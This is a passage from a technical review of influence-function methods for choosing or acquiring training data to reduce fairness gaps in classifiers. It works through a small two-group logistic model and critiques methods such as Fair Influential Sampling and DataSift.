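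For the smooth demographic parity gap, suppose that group 0 has $n_0$ training members with an average predicted probability of $\mu_0$. Through the first part, adding a member with probability $q$ changes the group's average by about $(q-\mu_0)/n_0$. If the group has 100 members averaging 0.30, adding someone with a probability of 0.90 raises the average by about 0.006 even if the parameters don't change. This could easily exceed the effect of the change in parameters, but it doesn't change the model's prediction for anyone. A ranking that includes this term would partly favour adding members of the disfavoured group whom the model already rates highly.

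*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) derives the same two parts for a gap defined on a population rather than on a trained model. Giving one person slightly more weight changes both the distribution being averaged over and the function being averaged.

*Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* allows its fairness measure to depend directly on the training weights, but its influence formula contains only the parameter term. The formula is correct when fairness is measured on a validation set, which is the paper's default. The paper permits training data as a fallback but reports better results with a validation set. With training data, the formula still makes sense if the people being compared stay fixed while the weights change.

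### A model with one parameter per group

We can check every number by hand in a very small model. Groups A and B have 10 training points each, with 6 positives in A and 3 in B. A logistic model has one parameter for each group, no other features, and no penalty. Once fitted, it gives everyone in A a probability of 0.6 and everyone in B 0.3. The smooth gap, A minus B, is 0.30 on any validation set that contains both groups. The smooth equal opportunity gap is also 0.30, because the model gives everyone in a group the same probability.

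The Hessian is diagonal. Half of the 20 points are in A, so its entry for A is $0.5\times0.6\times0.4 = 0.12$, and its entry for B is $0.5\times0.3\times0.7 = 0.105$. Adding a positive in B gives a gradient of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so the estimated shift in B's parameter is $0.7/(20\times0.105) = 0.333$. The gap's derivative with respect to that parameter is $-0.3\times0.7 = -0.21$, and the product is −0.07. The other three possible additions work the same way:

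| Added point | Estimated parameter shift | Estimated change in gap | Exact change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B positive | +0.333 | −0.07 | −0.064 |
| A negative | −0.250 | −0.06 | −0.055 |
| A positive | +0.167 | +0.04 | +0.036 |
| B negative | −0.143 | +0.03 | +0.027 |

Refitting gives the exact changes. For example, adding a fourth positive to B makes its rate 4/11, or 0.364. Every estimate is 10% too large, because the estimated change in a group's rate is $(y-p)/10$, where $p$ is the group's current rate, and the exact change is $(y-p)/11$. The estimates still rank the additions correctly because they are all too large by the same factor. If the groups had different sizes, the factors would differ, and two candidates with nearly equal effects could be ranked in the wrong order.

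The second-best addition narrows the gap without helping anyone in B. It lowers A's rate from 0.60 to about 0.55 and leaves B's at 0.30. The gap's score reflects only the difference between the rates, so it can't be used to tell whether A's rate fell or B's rose. Scoring the two groups' rates separately takes one more solve and shows which rate changed. The gap's score is the difference between these two scores.

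### Why the gap must be smooth, and what that costs

Now suppose that people with a probability above 0.5 get a positive decision. Everyone in A gets one and nobody in B does, so the gap in decisions is 1. All four additions have a score of zero, which is correct because none of them moves a group across the cutoff, but equal scores can't rank them. Three more negatives in A would take its rate below 0.5, so everyone would be rejected and the gap would drop from 1 to 0. In general, a gap in decisions stays flat until somebody crosses the cutoff and then jumps, so its derivative is either zero or undefined.

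The smooth gap can differ greatly from the gap in decisions. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call this difference the surrogate-fairness gap. It can be calculated by subtracting each person's smooth value from their 0-or-1 decision, averaging the results within each group, and subtracting one average from the other. In the two-group model, the averages are 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for A and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 for B, so the difference is 0.7.

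The smooth gap and the gap in decisions can even have opposite signs. Suppose that six of ten people in group A have a probability of 0.55 and four have 0.05, while in group B four of ten have 0.95 and six have 0.45. The average probability is 0.35 in A and 0.65 in B, so the smooth gap is −0.30. But A gets six positive decisions and B gets four, so the gap in decisions is +0.20. Records chosen to close the smooth gap would raise probabilities in A and lower them in B, which would tend to widen the gap in decisions. This is a reason to calculate both gaps before using either to rank data.

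Some substitutes for the decision are worse than the probability. The linear substitute is the model's raw score $f(x)$, the weighted sum before it becomes a probability. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that the linear gap, the difference between the two groups' average raw scores, ignores the model's intercept. Adding a constant to everyone's score can change many decisions, but the constant cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. A model can therefore have a linear gap of zero and still be very unfair. A training point that moved only the intercept would have zero influence on the linear gap, however many decisions it changed.

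The raw score is also unbounded, so a few people far from the cutoff can dominate the average. Yao and colleagues found that such people made up 7.6% of the test points in the Adult income data and 5.1% in COMPAS, and that the model classified nearly all of them as positive. Using a probability instead limits their effect on the average, because it can't exceed 1.

A steeper curve brings the smooth gap closer to the gap in decisions. Yao and colleagues replace the probability $\sigma(f)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, with $\sigma(wf)$ for some $w$ above 1. In their training experiments, this gave fairer classifiers than the unbounded substitutes. They warn that a very large $w$ makes training harder, because the gradients shrink.

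The steepness of the curve can also change a ranking. With $w = 5$, the smooth gap in the two-group model rises from 0.30 to 0.87, much closer to the true gap of 1. The estimated effect of an A negative becomes −0.129 and that of a B positive becomes −0.023, so the A negative replaces the B positive as the best addition. This happens because group A is nearer to the cutoff, and the steeper curve gives its movements more weight. The estimates also become less accurate, since refitting gives −0.170 and −0.043. A steeper curve is therefore more faithful to the decisions but harder to approximate with a straight line. Choosing a curve also involves a judgement about fairness, because the choice determines whether the point that raises B or the one that lowers A ranks first.

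Lohaus and colleagues found a further problem with flexible models when they trained kernel classifiers on 1,000 points from the Adult data while limiting the linear gap. When the models were only lightly regularised, tightening the limit had no effect on the gap in decisions. They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the limit by changing the scores of a few people. Their experiments tested constraints during training, not influence scores, but the results suggest that a record's predicted effect on a smooth gap is less trustworthy in a flexible model.

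### Signed and absolute gaps

The best value of a signed gap is zero, in the middle of its range, so a lower value isn't always better. Many papers therefore score the absolute gap. Away from zero, its gradient is

$$\nabla|F| = \operatorname{sign}(F)\,\nabla F,$$

so the score for the absolute gap is the signed score when the gap is positive and its negative when the gap is negative. If the gap moves from +0.01 to −0.01, the model has barely changed and each candidate's signed score is nearly the same. But the records that were best to add are now the worst, and the ranking must flip.

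To derive their scores, Wang, Wang and Liu assume that a particular group is favoured at the end of training, and they tell readers to reverse the sign if the other group is. They add that the sign of the gap between the groups sometimes flips after one optimisation step, which breaks the assumption. A stored list of "helpful" records therefore needs to include the sign of the gap.

The absolute value has no derivative at zero. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* treats this as unimportant in practice because a gap of exactly zero is rare, but the ranking can also go wrong when the gap is nonzero. Suppose the gap is +0.05 and three candidates have estimated effects of −0.09, −0.06 and −0.02. Ranking by the absolute gap's score puts the first candidate first, with a predicted absolute gap of −0.04, which is impossible. The predicted signed gaps are −0.04, −0.01 and +0.03, so the second candidate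 leaves the smallest absolute gap and the first leaves the largest. Keeping the signed gap and ranking by $|F + \text{estimated effect}|$ fixes this, and the same check guards against overshoot when adding many records.

Pradhan and colleagues build a similar safeguard into their definitions. They measure the gap as privileged minus protected, the reverse of the order used here, so a positive gap means bias against the protected group. They count a set of records as a root cause of bias only if retraining without it makes the gap smaller but not negative. Lohaus and colleagues also drop the absolute value in their training method. They adjust one setting that moves the model from favouring one group to favouring the other, and search for the point where it favours neither.

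When a fairness measure adds several absolute gaps, a record's score depends on the sign of each gap. Equalized odds, for example, adds the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates. If the first gap is +0.10 and the second is −0.10, a record that raises both by 0.02 has a score of zero, because it widens one gap and narrows the other by the same amount. If only one gap then crosses zero, only that part of each score changes sign, so the scores need recalculating and reversing the old ranking would be wrong.

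### Different points matter for loss and for fairness

Loss and fairness rank data differently because their gradients weight validation people differently. The loss gradient weights person $j$ by $q_j-y_j$, which is largest in magnitude for confident mistakes. The demographic parity gradient uses the weight $q_j(1-q_j)$, which ignores the label and is largest for borderline cases. If the validation set in the two-group model has the same rates as the training set, 60% in A and 30% in B, the validation loss is already at its minimum. Every candidate's score for loss is then zero, but the estimated effects on the gap range from −0.07 to +0.04.

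The six-point synthetic example from Bhatt and colleagues shows this difference, since the top points for loss and unfairness were not the same. In their tests on real data, the model correctly classified most of the points that increase unfairness. In the Adult data, for example, it correctly classified 418 of the 428 training points that influence scores marked as increasing unfairness.

That result needs caution, because exact leave-one-out marked only 87 points, 26 of them correctly classified, so the two lists can share at most 36 points. One possible reason is the cutoff. If the exact values are computed from decisions, most removals change no decision and have a value of zero, while a smooth score is rarely zero. The counts alone don't show whether the influence scores reflect real effects too small to change a decision or are wrong.

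The top of a ranking can also be repetitive. Bhatt and colleagues designed DIVINE, short for "diverse influential" points, to choose a set $\mathcal S$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal S} I_i + \gamma\,R(\mathcal S),$$

where $I_i$ is a point's influence, $R$ rewards sets whose members differ from one another, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. The method adds one point at a time, always the one that increases the total most. In data on law students, the eight points with the most influence on unfairness were all students who passed despite low admission test scores, and seven were men. With the diversity term, the list kept three such students and added five women with higher test scores who had failed. The second list reveals a pattern in the data that the first one misses.

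Another way to avoid smoothing decisions is to compare losses, which are already differentiable. In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate how removing a training point would change each group's total loss on the training data, and score the point by the difference between the two changes. If the model has fully converged and was trained without a penalty, the training gradients sum to zero. The two groups' total gradients are then exact opposites, so the score is twice the estimated effect on one group's loss.

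In the two-group model, each group has its own parameter, already at the value that minimises its loss, so all the IFFair scores are zero despite a demographic parity gap of 0.30. Real models share parameters between groups, and their scores can be informative. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used the scores to reweight training data for logistic regression on seven datasets, with four fairness measures each. When they gave each record its own weight, fairness improved by more than half in 19 of the 28 cases.

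## Scoring candidates whose label or group is unknown

An influence score depends on the gradient of the candidate's loss, which compares the model's prediction with the candidate's label. Many candidate pools have features but no labels. A lender, for example, may hold rejected applications without knowing who would have repaid. In active learning, an algorithm ranks the records in such a pool and people label only the ones it selects, so it must score each record before the label is available.

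### The label determines the sign

In logistic regression, a candidate with features $x$ and predicted probability $q$ has the gradient $(q-y)x$, so the estimated effect of adding it is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,s\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = (y-q)\,a, \qquad a = \frac{s\cdot x}{n}.$$

Both $q$ and $a$ are available without the label. The effect is $(1-q)a$ if the label is positive and $-qa$ if it is negative. These have opposite signs unless $a$ is zero, so a wrong label reverses the sign of the score. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prediction Performance through Influence Measure*, give a one-parameter example with positive feature values, in which every record with one label appears helpful and every record with the other appears harmful. With more features, $a$ is positive for some candidates and negative for others, but the sign of each candidate's score still depends on its label.

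The two-group model gave everyone in group A a probability of 0.6 and everyone in group B 0.3. The gap, A minus B, was 0.30, so a candidate with a negative score is helpful. Here $a$ is 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Someone in B scores −0.07 with a positive label and +0.03 with a negative label. Guessing the more likely label gives every B candidate a negative label and a score of +0.03, so they all appear harmful. Yet if the pool resembles the training data, three in ten of them have positive labels and would be the best records to add.

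A wrong guess also understates the size of the effect. The predicted label is the one closer to $q$, so it always gives the score that is smaller in magnitude. At $q=0.9$, if the candidate's label turns out to be negative, the effect is nine times the estimate and in the opposite direction.

### Filling in a missing label

Xu and Kazantsev (2019), in *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions*, set out several ways to handle the missing label. They treat a known label as the ideal case, since it leaves only the error of the linear estimate. The alternatives give very different scores in the two-group model:

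| How the label is filled in | Score of an A candidate | Score of a B candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Known, positive | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Known, negative | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Model's predicted label | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Average, using the model's probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Average, with equal weights | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Most favourable label | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Regression from features | 0 | 0 |

Averaging a candidate's score over its possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities, gives every candidate the same score. With two labels, the average is $q(1-q)a - (1-q)qa = 0$. Xu and Kazantsev prove this for models trained with cross-entropy loss, for any number of classes and any quantity the score targets. If the loss includes a penalty on large parameters, the shared score is a nonzero constant. They also averaged the results of exact retraining on each possible label, but the values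 fell in such a narrow range that noise could determine their order.

This result probably explains a finding in *Influence Selection for Active Learning* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021). The paper's method, ISAL, can average the gradient over the $K$ most likely classes, weighted by the model's probabilities, but it worked best with $K=1$, which uses only the predicted label. With every class included, the weighted gradients would cancel. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, ISAL needed at least 12% fewer labels than the best competing method. This reduction may be overstated, because Liu and colleagues measured influence on the test set itself in their image-classification experiments.

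Equal weights avoid the cancellation by treating both labels as equally likely. In the table, this makes both groups look helpful, and B more so. But the preference for B comes entirely from assuming that half of B is positive. If the real rate is 30%, adding members of B has an average effect of zero.

In *Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation*, Xiao and Liu (2024) compute a candidate's influence under every possible label, assign it the most favourable one and train on it without asking for the true label. They started logistic regressions with 300 labelled records and added 100 more over ten rounds. The method reached higher accuracy than nine baselines on all nine datasets. When they kept the selection rule but trained on true labels, accuracy was lower on every dataset, and on two it was below that of random selection. A candidate's score under its most favourable label is therefore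 a poor guide to its effect under its true label.

Inventing labels is riskier for demographic parity than for accuracy. Suppose ten more people join group B in the two-group model, and three of them are truly positive. Training on the true labels leaves both B's rate and the gap at 0.30. Training on the most favourable labels, which mark all ten as positive and are false for seven of them, raises B's rate to 13/20, or 0.65, and changes the gap to −0.05. Validation loss would penalise this if the validation labels were accurate, but the demographic parity gap does not depend on true outcomes.

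A regression can instead predict the score from features. IBDS, a method Xiao and Liu compare with their own, computes scores for labelled training points, fits a regression to them and applies it to the pool. DataSift, a data acquisition system, also predicts scores by regression. Such a regression averages the scores of similar training points with different labels, and when the model fits well, those scores largely cancel. For example, group A's training points include six positives scoring +0.04 each and four negatives scoring −0.06 each, which average to zero. The regression can predict scores away from zero only where the model's errors on similar records tend to be in the same direction.

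Results for accuracy suggest that none of these substitutes is dependable. In Xiao and Liu's tests, ISAL and IBDS each beat random selection on only four of the nine datasets. Xu and Kazantsev found on two real datasets that influence scores didn't consistently beat simple baselines unless the labels were known. The linear approximation probably wasn't the cause, because in a separate test with 50 labelled film-review sentences and 500 candidates, their estimates tracked the effects of retraining fairly well under each way of filling in the label. However, the rankings of the candidates varied greatly depending on how the label was filled in.

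### Averaging over a second model

If a candidate's true probability of a positive label is $p$, its expected effect is

$$p(1-q)a - (1-p)qa = (p-q)\,a.$$

Without the label, then, a score can only find places where the model is wrong on average, and it needs an estimate of $p$ that differs from $q$. Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, get that estimate from a separate ensemble of models. Their method, GOIMDA, works as follows:

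1. Train the main model on the labelled data. Train several other networks from different random starts, each on a different subset of the same data.
2. Choose a differentiable objective, such as the loss on a target dataset, and compute its gradient and the inverse-Hessian product.
3. Score every unlabelled candidate by its influence on the objective, averaged over possible labels with the ensemble's probabilities.
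4. Ask for the label of the candidate with the best score, add it to the training data and start again.

For logistic regression, the score is $(\tilde p-q)a$, where $\tilde p$ is the ensemble's average probability. Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues describe it as goal alignment multiplied by prediction bias. Goal alignment measures how far the candidate would move the objective, and prediction bias measures how far the main model's prediction is from the estimated truth. If the ensemble gave B a probability of 0.4 against the main model's 0.3, every B candidate would score −0.01. This is a seventh of the score of a known B positive, because the ensemble gives all B candidates the same probability, whether or not they are positive.

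The method works only if the ensemble is closer to the truth than the main model, which is not guaranteed when both learn from the same data. In the two-group model, an ensemble whose members each leave out one training point averages exactly 0.3 for B, so the scores are again all zero. In a simulation with 20 features, Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues compared using the estimated bias with using the true bias, which they knew because they had generated the data. Using the estimate required only slightly more labels to reach a given accuracy. Using a constant vector instead was worse, but still better than random selection.

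GOIMDA needed a median of 1,150 labels to reach 95% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. BALD, which selects points by the model's uncertainty, needed 1,589, and random selection needed 4,522. The other tests covered handwritten letters, film reviews, minimising noisy functions and tuning training settings. None of the tests targeted a fairness gap. The method could target a smooth demographic parity gap, but how well it would perform is unknown.

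### Why the candidate's group is not needed

A missing group matters much less than a missing label. Group membership enters the score through $\nabla F$, which is computed on the validation set, while the candidate contributes only $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The training loss doesn't depend on the group, so two candidates with the same features and label get the same score even if they belong to different groups.

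Scoring a candidate requires knowing its group in only two cases. If the model uses the group as a feature, as the two-group model does, the gradient can't be computed without it. And if the gap is measured on the training data instead of a fixed validation set, the candidate's group membership changes the group averages.

Scoring a large pool may therefore require group labels for only a few hundred people. However, mistakes in those labels affect every score, because all candidates share the same $\nabla F$. Leaving out the candidates' group also does not make the selection independent of it. If people in one group tend to have the features that narrow the gap, they will rank higher.

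### Fair Influential Sampling

*Fairness Without Harm* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this property for active learning. Its method, Fair Influential Sampling, searches for unlabelled records that should reduce unfairness without lowering accuracy, using group labels only from the validation set. It scores candidates with the gradient-only variant, which replaces $\frac1n H^{-1}$ with a learning rate $\eta$.

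The accuracy score is the change in loss, summed over the validation points $v_j$, after one step of gradient descent on a candidate $z$ from the current parameters $\theta_t$. The fairness score is the change in a fairness loss $\phi$, which can be a smooth version of any group criterion. Linear approximation gives

$$I_{\text{acc}}(z) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\sum_j\nabla L(v_j,\theta_t), \qquad I_{\text{fair}}(z) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\sum_j\nabla\phi(v_j,\theta_t).$$

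Negative values mean improvement. On their conference poster, Pang and colleagues use averages instead of sums, which doesn't change the ranking.

The method first trains a model on the labelled data and records its validation accuracy. It then repeats these steps for 10 to 20 rounds:

1. Give each candidate a provisional label, choosing the one for which $|I_{\text{acc}}|$ is smallest.
2. Keep only the candidates with $I_{\text{acc}}\le 0$ and $I_{\text{fair}}\le 0$, meaning that the estimate predicts no harm to either accuracy or fairness.
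3. Ask for the true labels of the candidates with the lowest fairness scores. Recompute their scores, discard those that no longer qualify, and continue until there are enough.
4. Continue training on the selected records. Accept the new model if its validation accuracy is above the starting value minus a tolerance.

Pang and colleagues argue that the provisional label will usually match the model's prediction. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, it always does, because both scores are proportional to $y-q$ and the label closer to $q$ gives the smaller value. In the third step, if the true label differs from the provisional one, both scores change sign, so a candidate that passed the filter fails it. The method therefore keeps only records that the model already classifies correctly.

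Checking the true labels catches wrong guesses, but only after each discarded record has been labeled. If a quarter of the guesses are wrong, collecting 256 usable records takes about 341 labels. The filter also can't recover useful records that it rejected because of a wrong guess. In the two-group model, the predicted labels make every candidate look harmful to fairness, so the filter rejects them all, including the B positives and A negatives, all of which would help.

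The acceptance test is looser than the paper's title suggests. Pang and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.05, so a model still passes if its validation accuracy falls by almost five percentage points.

Two theorems support the approach. The first bounds the expected loss on test data, and the second bounds the risk disparity, which is the difference between one group's expected loss and that of the whole population. Both assume that the training and test data mix the same component populations in different proportions and that losses stay below a fixed limit. The second also assumes smooth expected losses, bounded gradients and a small learning rate. Its proof further assumes that a model trained on one group does at least as well on that group as on the whole population, which can be false if the group's outcomes are harder to predict.

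Neither theorem contains the influence score, so neither guarantees that the selected records reduce unfairness. Under a further assumption about calibration, Pang and colleagues prove that risk disparity is a lower bound on the demographic parity gap, but reducing risk disparity doesn't necessarily reduce that gap.

### Results on CelebA, Adult and COMPAS

The experiments used three datasets and three random seeds. One dataset, CelebA, has 202,599 images of celebrities' faces. The models predicted whether a person was smiling, attractive or young, or had a big nose, and the groups were defined by gender. Pang and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, on 2% of the training images and left the rest as the pool. To save computation, they used only the last two layers for the scores. Each round added 256 images, and the validation set had 1,996.

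For the Adult income data and COMPAS, the researchers trained small neural networks on 20% of the training data and selected examples from the remaining 80%. They compared people under 30 with older people in Adult, and African American defendants with other defendants in COMPAS. The validation sets had 1,800 people for Adult and 247 for COMPAS. Scoring used the groups of the people in these sets, but the researchers had already used everyone's group to balance the two datasets, which would not be possible if groups were unknown.

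The baselines were the initial model, random selection, BALD, ISAL, and Just Train Twice, which trains again with 20 times the weight on misclassified records. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the absolute demographic parity gap:

| Method | CelebA, young | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 75.5%, 0.190 | 66.5%, 0.255 | 67.5%, 0.333 |
| Random selection | 76.3%, 0.158 | 76.5%, 0.209 | 68.9%, 0.305 |
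| BALD | 77.6%, 0.165 | 76.7%, 0.203 | 68.8%, 0.313 |
| ISAL | 78.1%, 0.180 | 76.5%, 0.215 | 69.7%, 0.308 |
| Just Train Twice | 77.4%, 0.167 | 75.1%, 0.262 | 64.6%, 0.240 |
| Fair Influential Sampling | 76.3%, 0.104 | 76.6%, 0.214 | 69.0%, 0.299 |

Fair Influential Sampling's clearest gain was on CelebA. When predicting youth, it matched random selection's accuracy, with a gap about a third smaller, although the gap's standard deviation was 0.059. When predicting attractiveness, it reduced the gap from 0.367 to 0.285, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower than random selection's.

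The tabular results are much weaker. On Adult, the demographic parity gap was slightly larger than with random selection. The equal opportunity gap was 0.113, compared with 0.127 for random selection, but it was already 0.115 in the initial model. On COMPAS, the improvement over random selection was 0.006, and both results had standard deviations above 0.02.

Pang and colleagues also plotted estimated against actual influence but did not report a correlation coefficient. Most points lay close to the diagonal, and some lay well away from it. Influence here means the change over one gradient step, so the agreement supports the linear approximation of that step but provides little evidence about the effect of training on a record to convergence.

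They conclude from further tests that the method still works with smaller validation sets. On the smiling task, cutting the set to a fifth raised the gap from 0.084 to 0.117. On COMPAS, cutting it to a twentieth, or about 12 people, left a gap of 0.289, compared with 0.313 for the full set. Twelve people are hardly enough to give a reliable gradient for the difference between two groups, so the COMPAS results may be due more to noise than to the fairness scores.

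The most demanding baseline also used the validation set's group labels. It further trained the randomly expanded model on the validation set with a fairness penalty. On the smiling task, its gap was slightly smaller than Fair Influential Sampling's (0.115 against 0.122), but its accuracy was much lower (80.1% against 87.7%). On Adult, however, it reached 76.2% accuracy, and its gap of 0.161 was well below Fair Influential Sampling's 0.214 in the main experiment.

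## Choosing batches of new data by predicted effect on fairness

Once every candidate has a score, someone still has to decide how many records to take from the top of the list, whether to rescore the rest along the way, and when to stop. DataSift, which Hasan and Pradhan built around influence scores, handles these decisions with a search that retrains the model after every batch. When they used the influence ranking without the search, it went wrong in a different way on each of three datasets.

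### How DataSift works

DataSift takes these steps:

1. Compute the influence score of every training point on the fairness gap.
2. Fit a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) that predicts the scores from the points' features.
3. Use the regression to predict a score for every record in the pool.
4. Divide the pool into partitions.
5. Choose a partition, favouring those that have done well so far and those that the search has rarely tried.
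6. Add the top-ranked batch from that partition to the training data and retrain.
7. Keep the batch if it helped and reject it if it didn't. Update the partition's record and go back to step 5.

A simpler variant draws the batch at random from the chosen partition. Only the first three steps use influence functions.

The regression in step 2 makes sense only if the pool's labels are missing. If the labels are available, scoring a candidate for a logistic regression takes two dot products, one to get its predicted probability and one with the vector $s$. The ridge regression takes one dot product, so it saves almost no computation and adds error.

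Without labels, the scores of similar training points mostly cancel when the model fits well, as in the two-group model. The formula for the ridge coefficients shows where they don't:

$$w = \Big(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i I_i\,x_i.$$

Here $I_i$ is training point $i$'s estimated effect, which is proportional to the model's error on it, $y_i-q_i$. Each entry of the last sum adds up these errors, each multiplied by a product of two features. Training an unpenalised logistic regression makes the errors sum to zero when multiplied by any one feature, so the predicted ranking is informative only where the model gets some combination of features wrong. For example, it might underestimate the incomes of women with degrees while being right on average about women and about graduates.

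### Choosing a partition

Choosing a partition is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best while playing. Always picking the partition with the best record so far can miss a better one that had an unlucky first batch, while trying them all equally wastes batches on the worse ones.

The rule comes from AutoData, which Chai, Liu and colleagues, in *Selective Data Acquisition in the Wild for Model Charging*, designed to improve a model's performance using data from many outside sources. AutoData groups the pool into clusters of similar records by fitting a mixture of normal distributions. It samples a small batch from one cluster, retrains, and measures the change in validation performance, $\Delta$. Clusters close to the sampled one share in the credit or blame. If the batch came from cluster $i$, cluster $j$ receives the reward

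$$r_j = \Delta\left(1-\frac{d_{ij}}{\tau}\right) \quad\text{if } d_{ij}<\tau,$$

and zero otherwise. Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two clusters, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the cutoff for being neighbours. The sampled cluster is at distance zero from itself and gets the full $\Delta$. For a fairness goal, the natural $\Delta$ is the fall in the absolute gap.

AutoData then picks the cluster with the highest upper confidence bound:

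$$U_i = R_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i+1}}.$$

$R_i$ is the cluster's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of times it has received a reward or penalty, and $n$ is the total of these counts over all clusters. The second term is a bonus for clusters with few rewards or penalties so far. It shrinks as $n_i$ grows, and the constant $\alpha$ sets its size.

Chai and colleagues give an example with five clusters, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The first batch raises performance by 0.01, so its cluster gets a reward of 0.01, and a neighbour at distance 0.1 gets 0.008. The bounds for these two clusters are 0.052 and 0.050. The other three clusters have higher bounds of 0.059, which come entirely from the bonus, so the next batch comes from one of them even though the first batch helped.

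Hasan and Pradhan print the formula with the fraction inside the logarithm, as $\ln\frac{n}{n_i+1}$. If the counts mean the same as in AutoData, this version fails in the first round, when only one partition has received a reward. Then $n$ and $n_i$ are both 1, and the logarithm of one half is negative, so the square root has no real value. This looks like a misplaced bracket, so anyone reimplementing DataSift from the paper should use AutoData's version.

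The constant $\alpha$ also needs to suit the size of the rewards. Suppose there are ten partitions, the search has tried each of them twice, and partitions don't share rewards with their neighbours. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bonus is 0.071 for a partition with two tries and would be 0.061 for one with three. The 0.01 difference is as large as the effect of a good batch on a fairness gap, so the search would try the partitions almost in turn and learn little from their rewards.

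### The alternatives DataSift competes with

AutoData and Slice Tuner are DataSift's main baselines. AutoData uses clustering, random batches and retraining instead of scores for individual records. Chai and colleagues report that it improves performance by up to 14.8% on tables and 8.3% on images. They also built a version in which a neural network learns which cluster to choose, because they considered the fixed rule above too rigid. Neither version selects data to reduce a fairness gap.

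*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) works on slices, which are subsets of the data that the user defines in advance. It trains models on samples of different sizes to estimate a learning curve for each slice, which shows how the loss falls as data is added. It then calculates how much data to acquire for each slice to reduce both loss and unfairness. It can update the curves as new data arrives. Tae and Whang regard acquiring data as the most expensive step, particularly when people collect it by hand, so they're willing to use more computation to reduce the amount of data they need.

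Slice Tuner defines unfairness differently, as a gap in the model's performance between slices, but equal performance doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In the two-group model with a cutoff of 0.5, the decisions are right for 60% of A and 70% of B. A is worse off in accuracy, but everyone in A gets a positive decision and nobody in B does. More data for A wouldn't reduce this difference in treatment, and if the new records resembled the old ones, it wouldn't change the model at all.

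### The main results

Hasan and Pradhan tested DataSift on six datasets, with logistic regression as the default model. The target was a gap of 0.01, and the method could acquire at most 20% of the pool. DataSift needed 4 to 8%.

That is a small share, which favours DataSift if each record costs money. The saving depends on whether rejected batches also cost money. The search has to train on a batch before it can reject it, and training needs labels. AutoData assumes the pool is already labelled, so rejecting a batch uses only computing time. If the buyer pays for labels, a rejected batch costs as much as an accepted one and adds nothing to the model.

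A target of 0.01 is also hard to verify on a modest amount of data. If the evaluation set has 500 people in each group and about 40% of them get a positive decision, the standard error of the measured gap is about 0.03, so a model with a measured gap of 0.01 could easily have a true gap of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,800 people in each group. Comparing two models on the same people is less noisy because the models agree on most decisions, so a small evaluation set can still show that one batch was better than another. But a search that keeps whatever improves the gap on one set of people will tend to overfit to that set, so the final gap needs to be measured on different people.

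### Using the influence ranking alone

The ablation that matters most for judging influence scores drops the bandit search and selects by influence ranking alone. Three of the results are poor:

- On Adult, the selection pushed the gap past zero and left the model with the opposite bias.
- On ACSIncome, which asks for a prediction of income from US census survey data, it reached the target with 12% of the pool, but accuracy fell by nearly 23%.
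- On ACSEmployment, which uses the same survey to predict whether someone has a job, it had still not reached the target after 20% of the pool.

All three failures can come from following a single list that was scored only once. The two-group model is small enough to show how.

Its smooth gap is 0.30, and the best record to add is a positive in B, with an estimated effect of −0.07. Suppose the pool contains many such records. A ranking fixed at the start gives them all the same top score, so the method keeps adding B positives. The last column below gives the accuracy of the decisions on a population where the groups are the same size and have the original rates of positives.

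| B positives added | Gap predicted by adding up scores | Gap after refitting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.236 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 65% |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.067 | 45% |
| 8 | −0.26 | −0.011 | 45% |
| 20 | −1.10 | −0.167 | 45% |

Adding B positives can overshoot, narrowing the gap at first and then, from the eighth record, widening it in the other direction. The list doesn't show where to stop, because each score gives a direction and a size relative to the original model. Summing the scores doesn't show this either, since the sum predicts that five records will close the gap, while refitting the model shows that it takes eight. Overshoot probably explains the result on Adult. The records that corrected the original bias stayed at the top of the list after that bias had gone, when the sign of every score should have flipped.

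Even checking the gap after every record may not be enough to bring it within a narrow range. The gap is +0.012 with seven B positives and −0.011 with eight, so adding the eighth takes it from above the target range of ±0.01 to below it. Batches of 50 or 100 records can change the gap far more.

The score for demographic parity has no term for accuracy, so the ranking puts adding positives to B ahead of adding negatives to A, even though adding positives to B loses more accuracy. The fifth B positive raises B's probability above 0.5, so everyone gets a positive decision and the gap in decisions closes completely. But 70% of B are truly negative, so accuracy in that group drops from 70% to 30%, and overall accuracy falls by 20 points. Adding three negatives to A also closes the gap, by rejecting everyone, but overall accuracy falls by only 10 points.

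Redundant points make the damage worse. The predicted scores are a linear function of the features, so the top-ranked records lie far along one direction in feature space and tend to resemble each other. On a large dataset, 12% of the pool could be thousands of similar records that all shift the model's coefficients in the same direction, and a logistic regression has to fit these records and all the others with a single set of coefficients. This seems the most likely explanation for the ACSIncome result, although we can't tell from a single accuracy figure which records caused the damage. Drawing from different partitions, as DataSift does, should reduce the problem.

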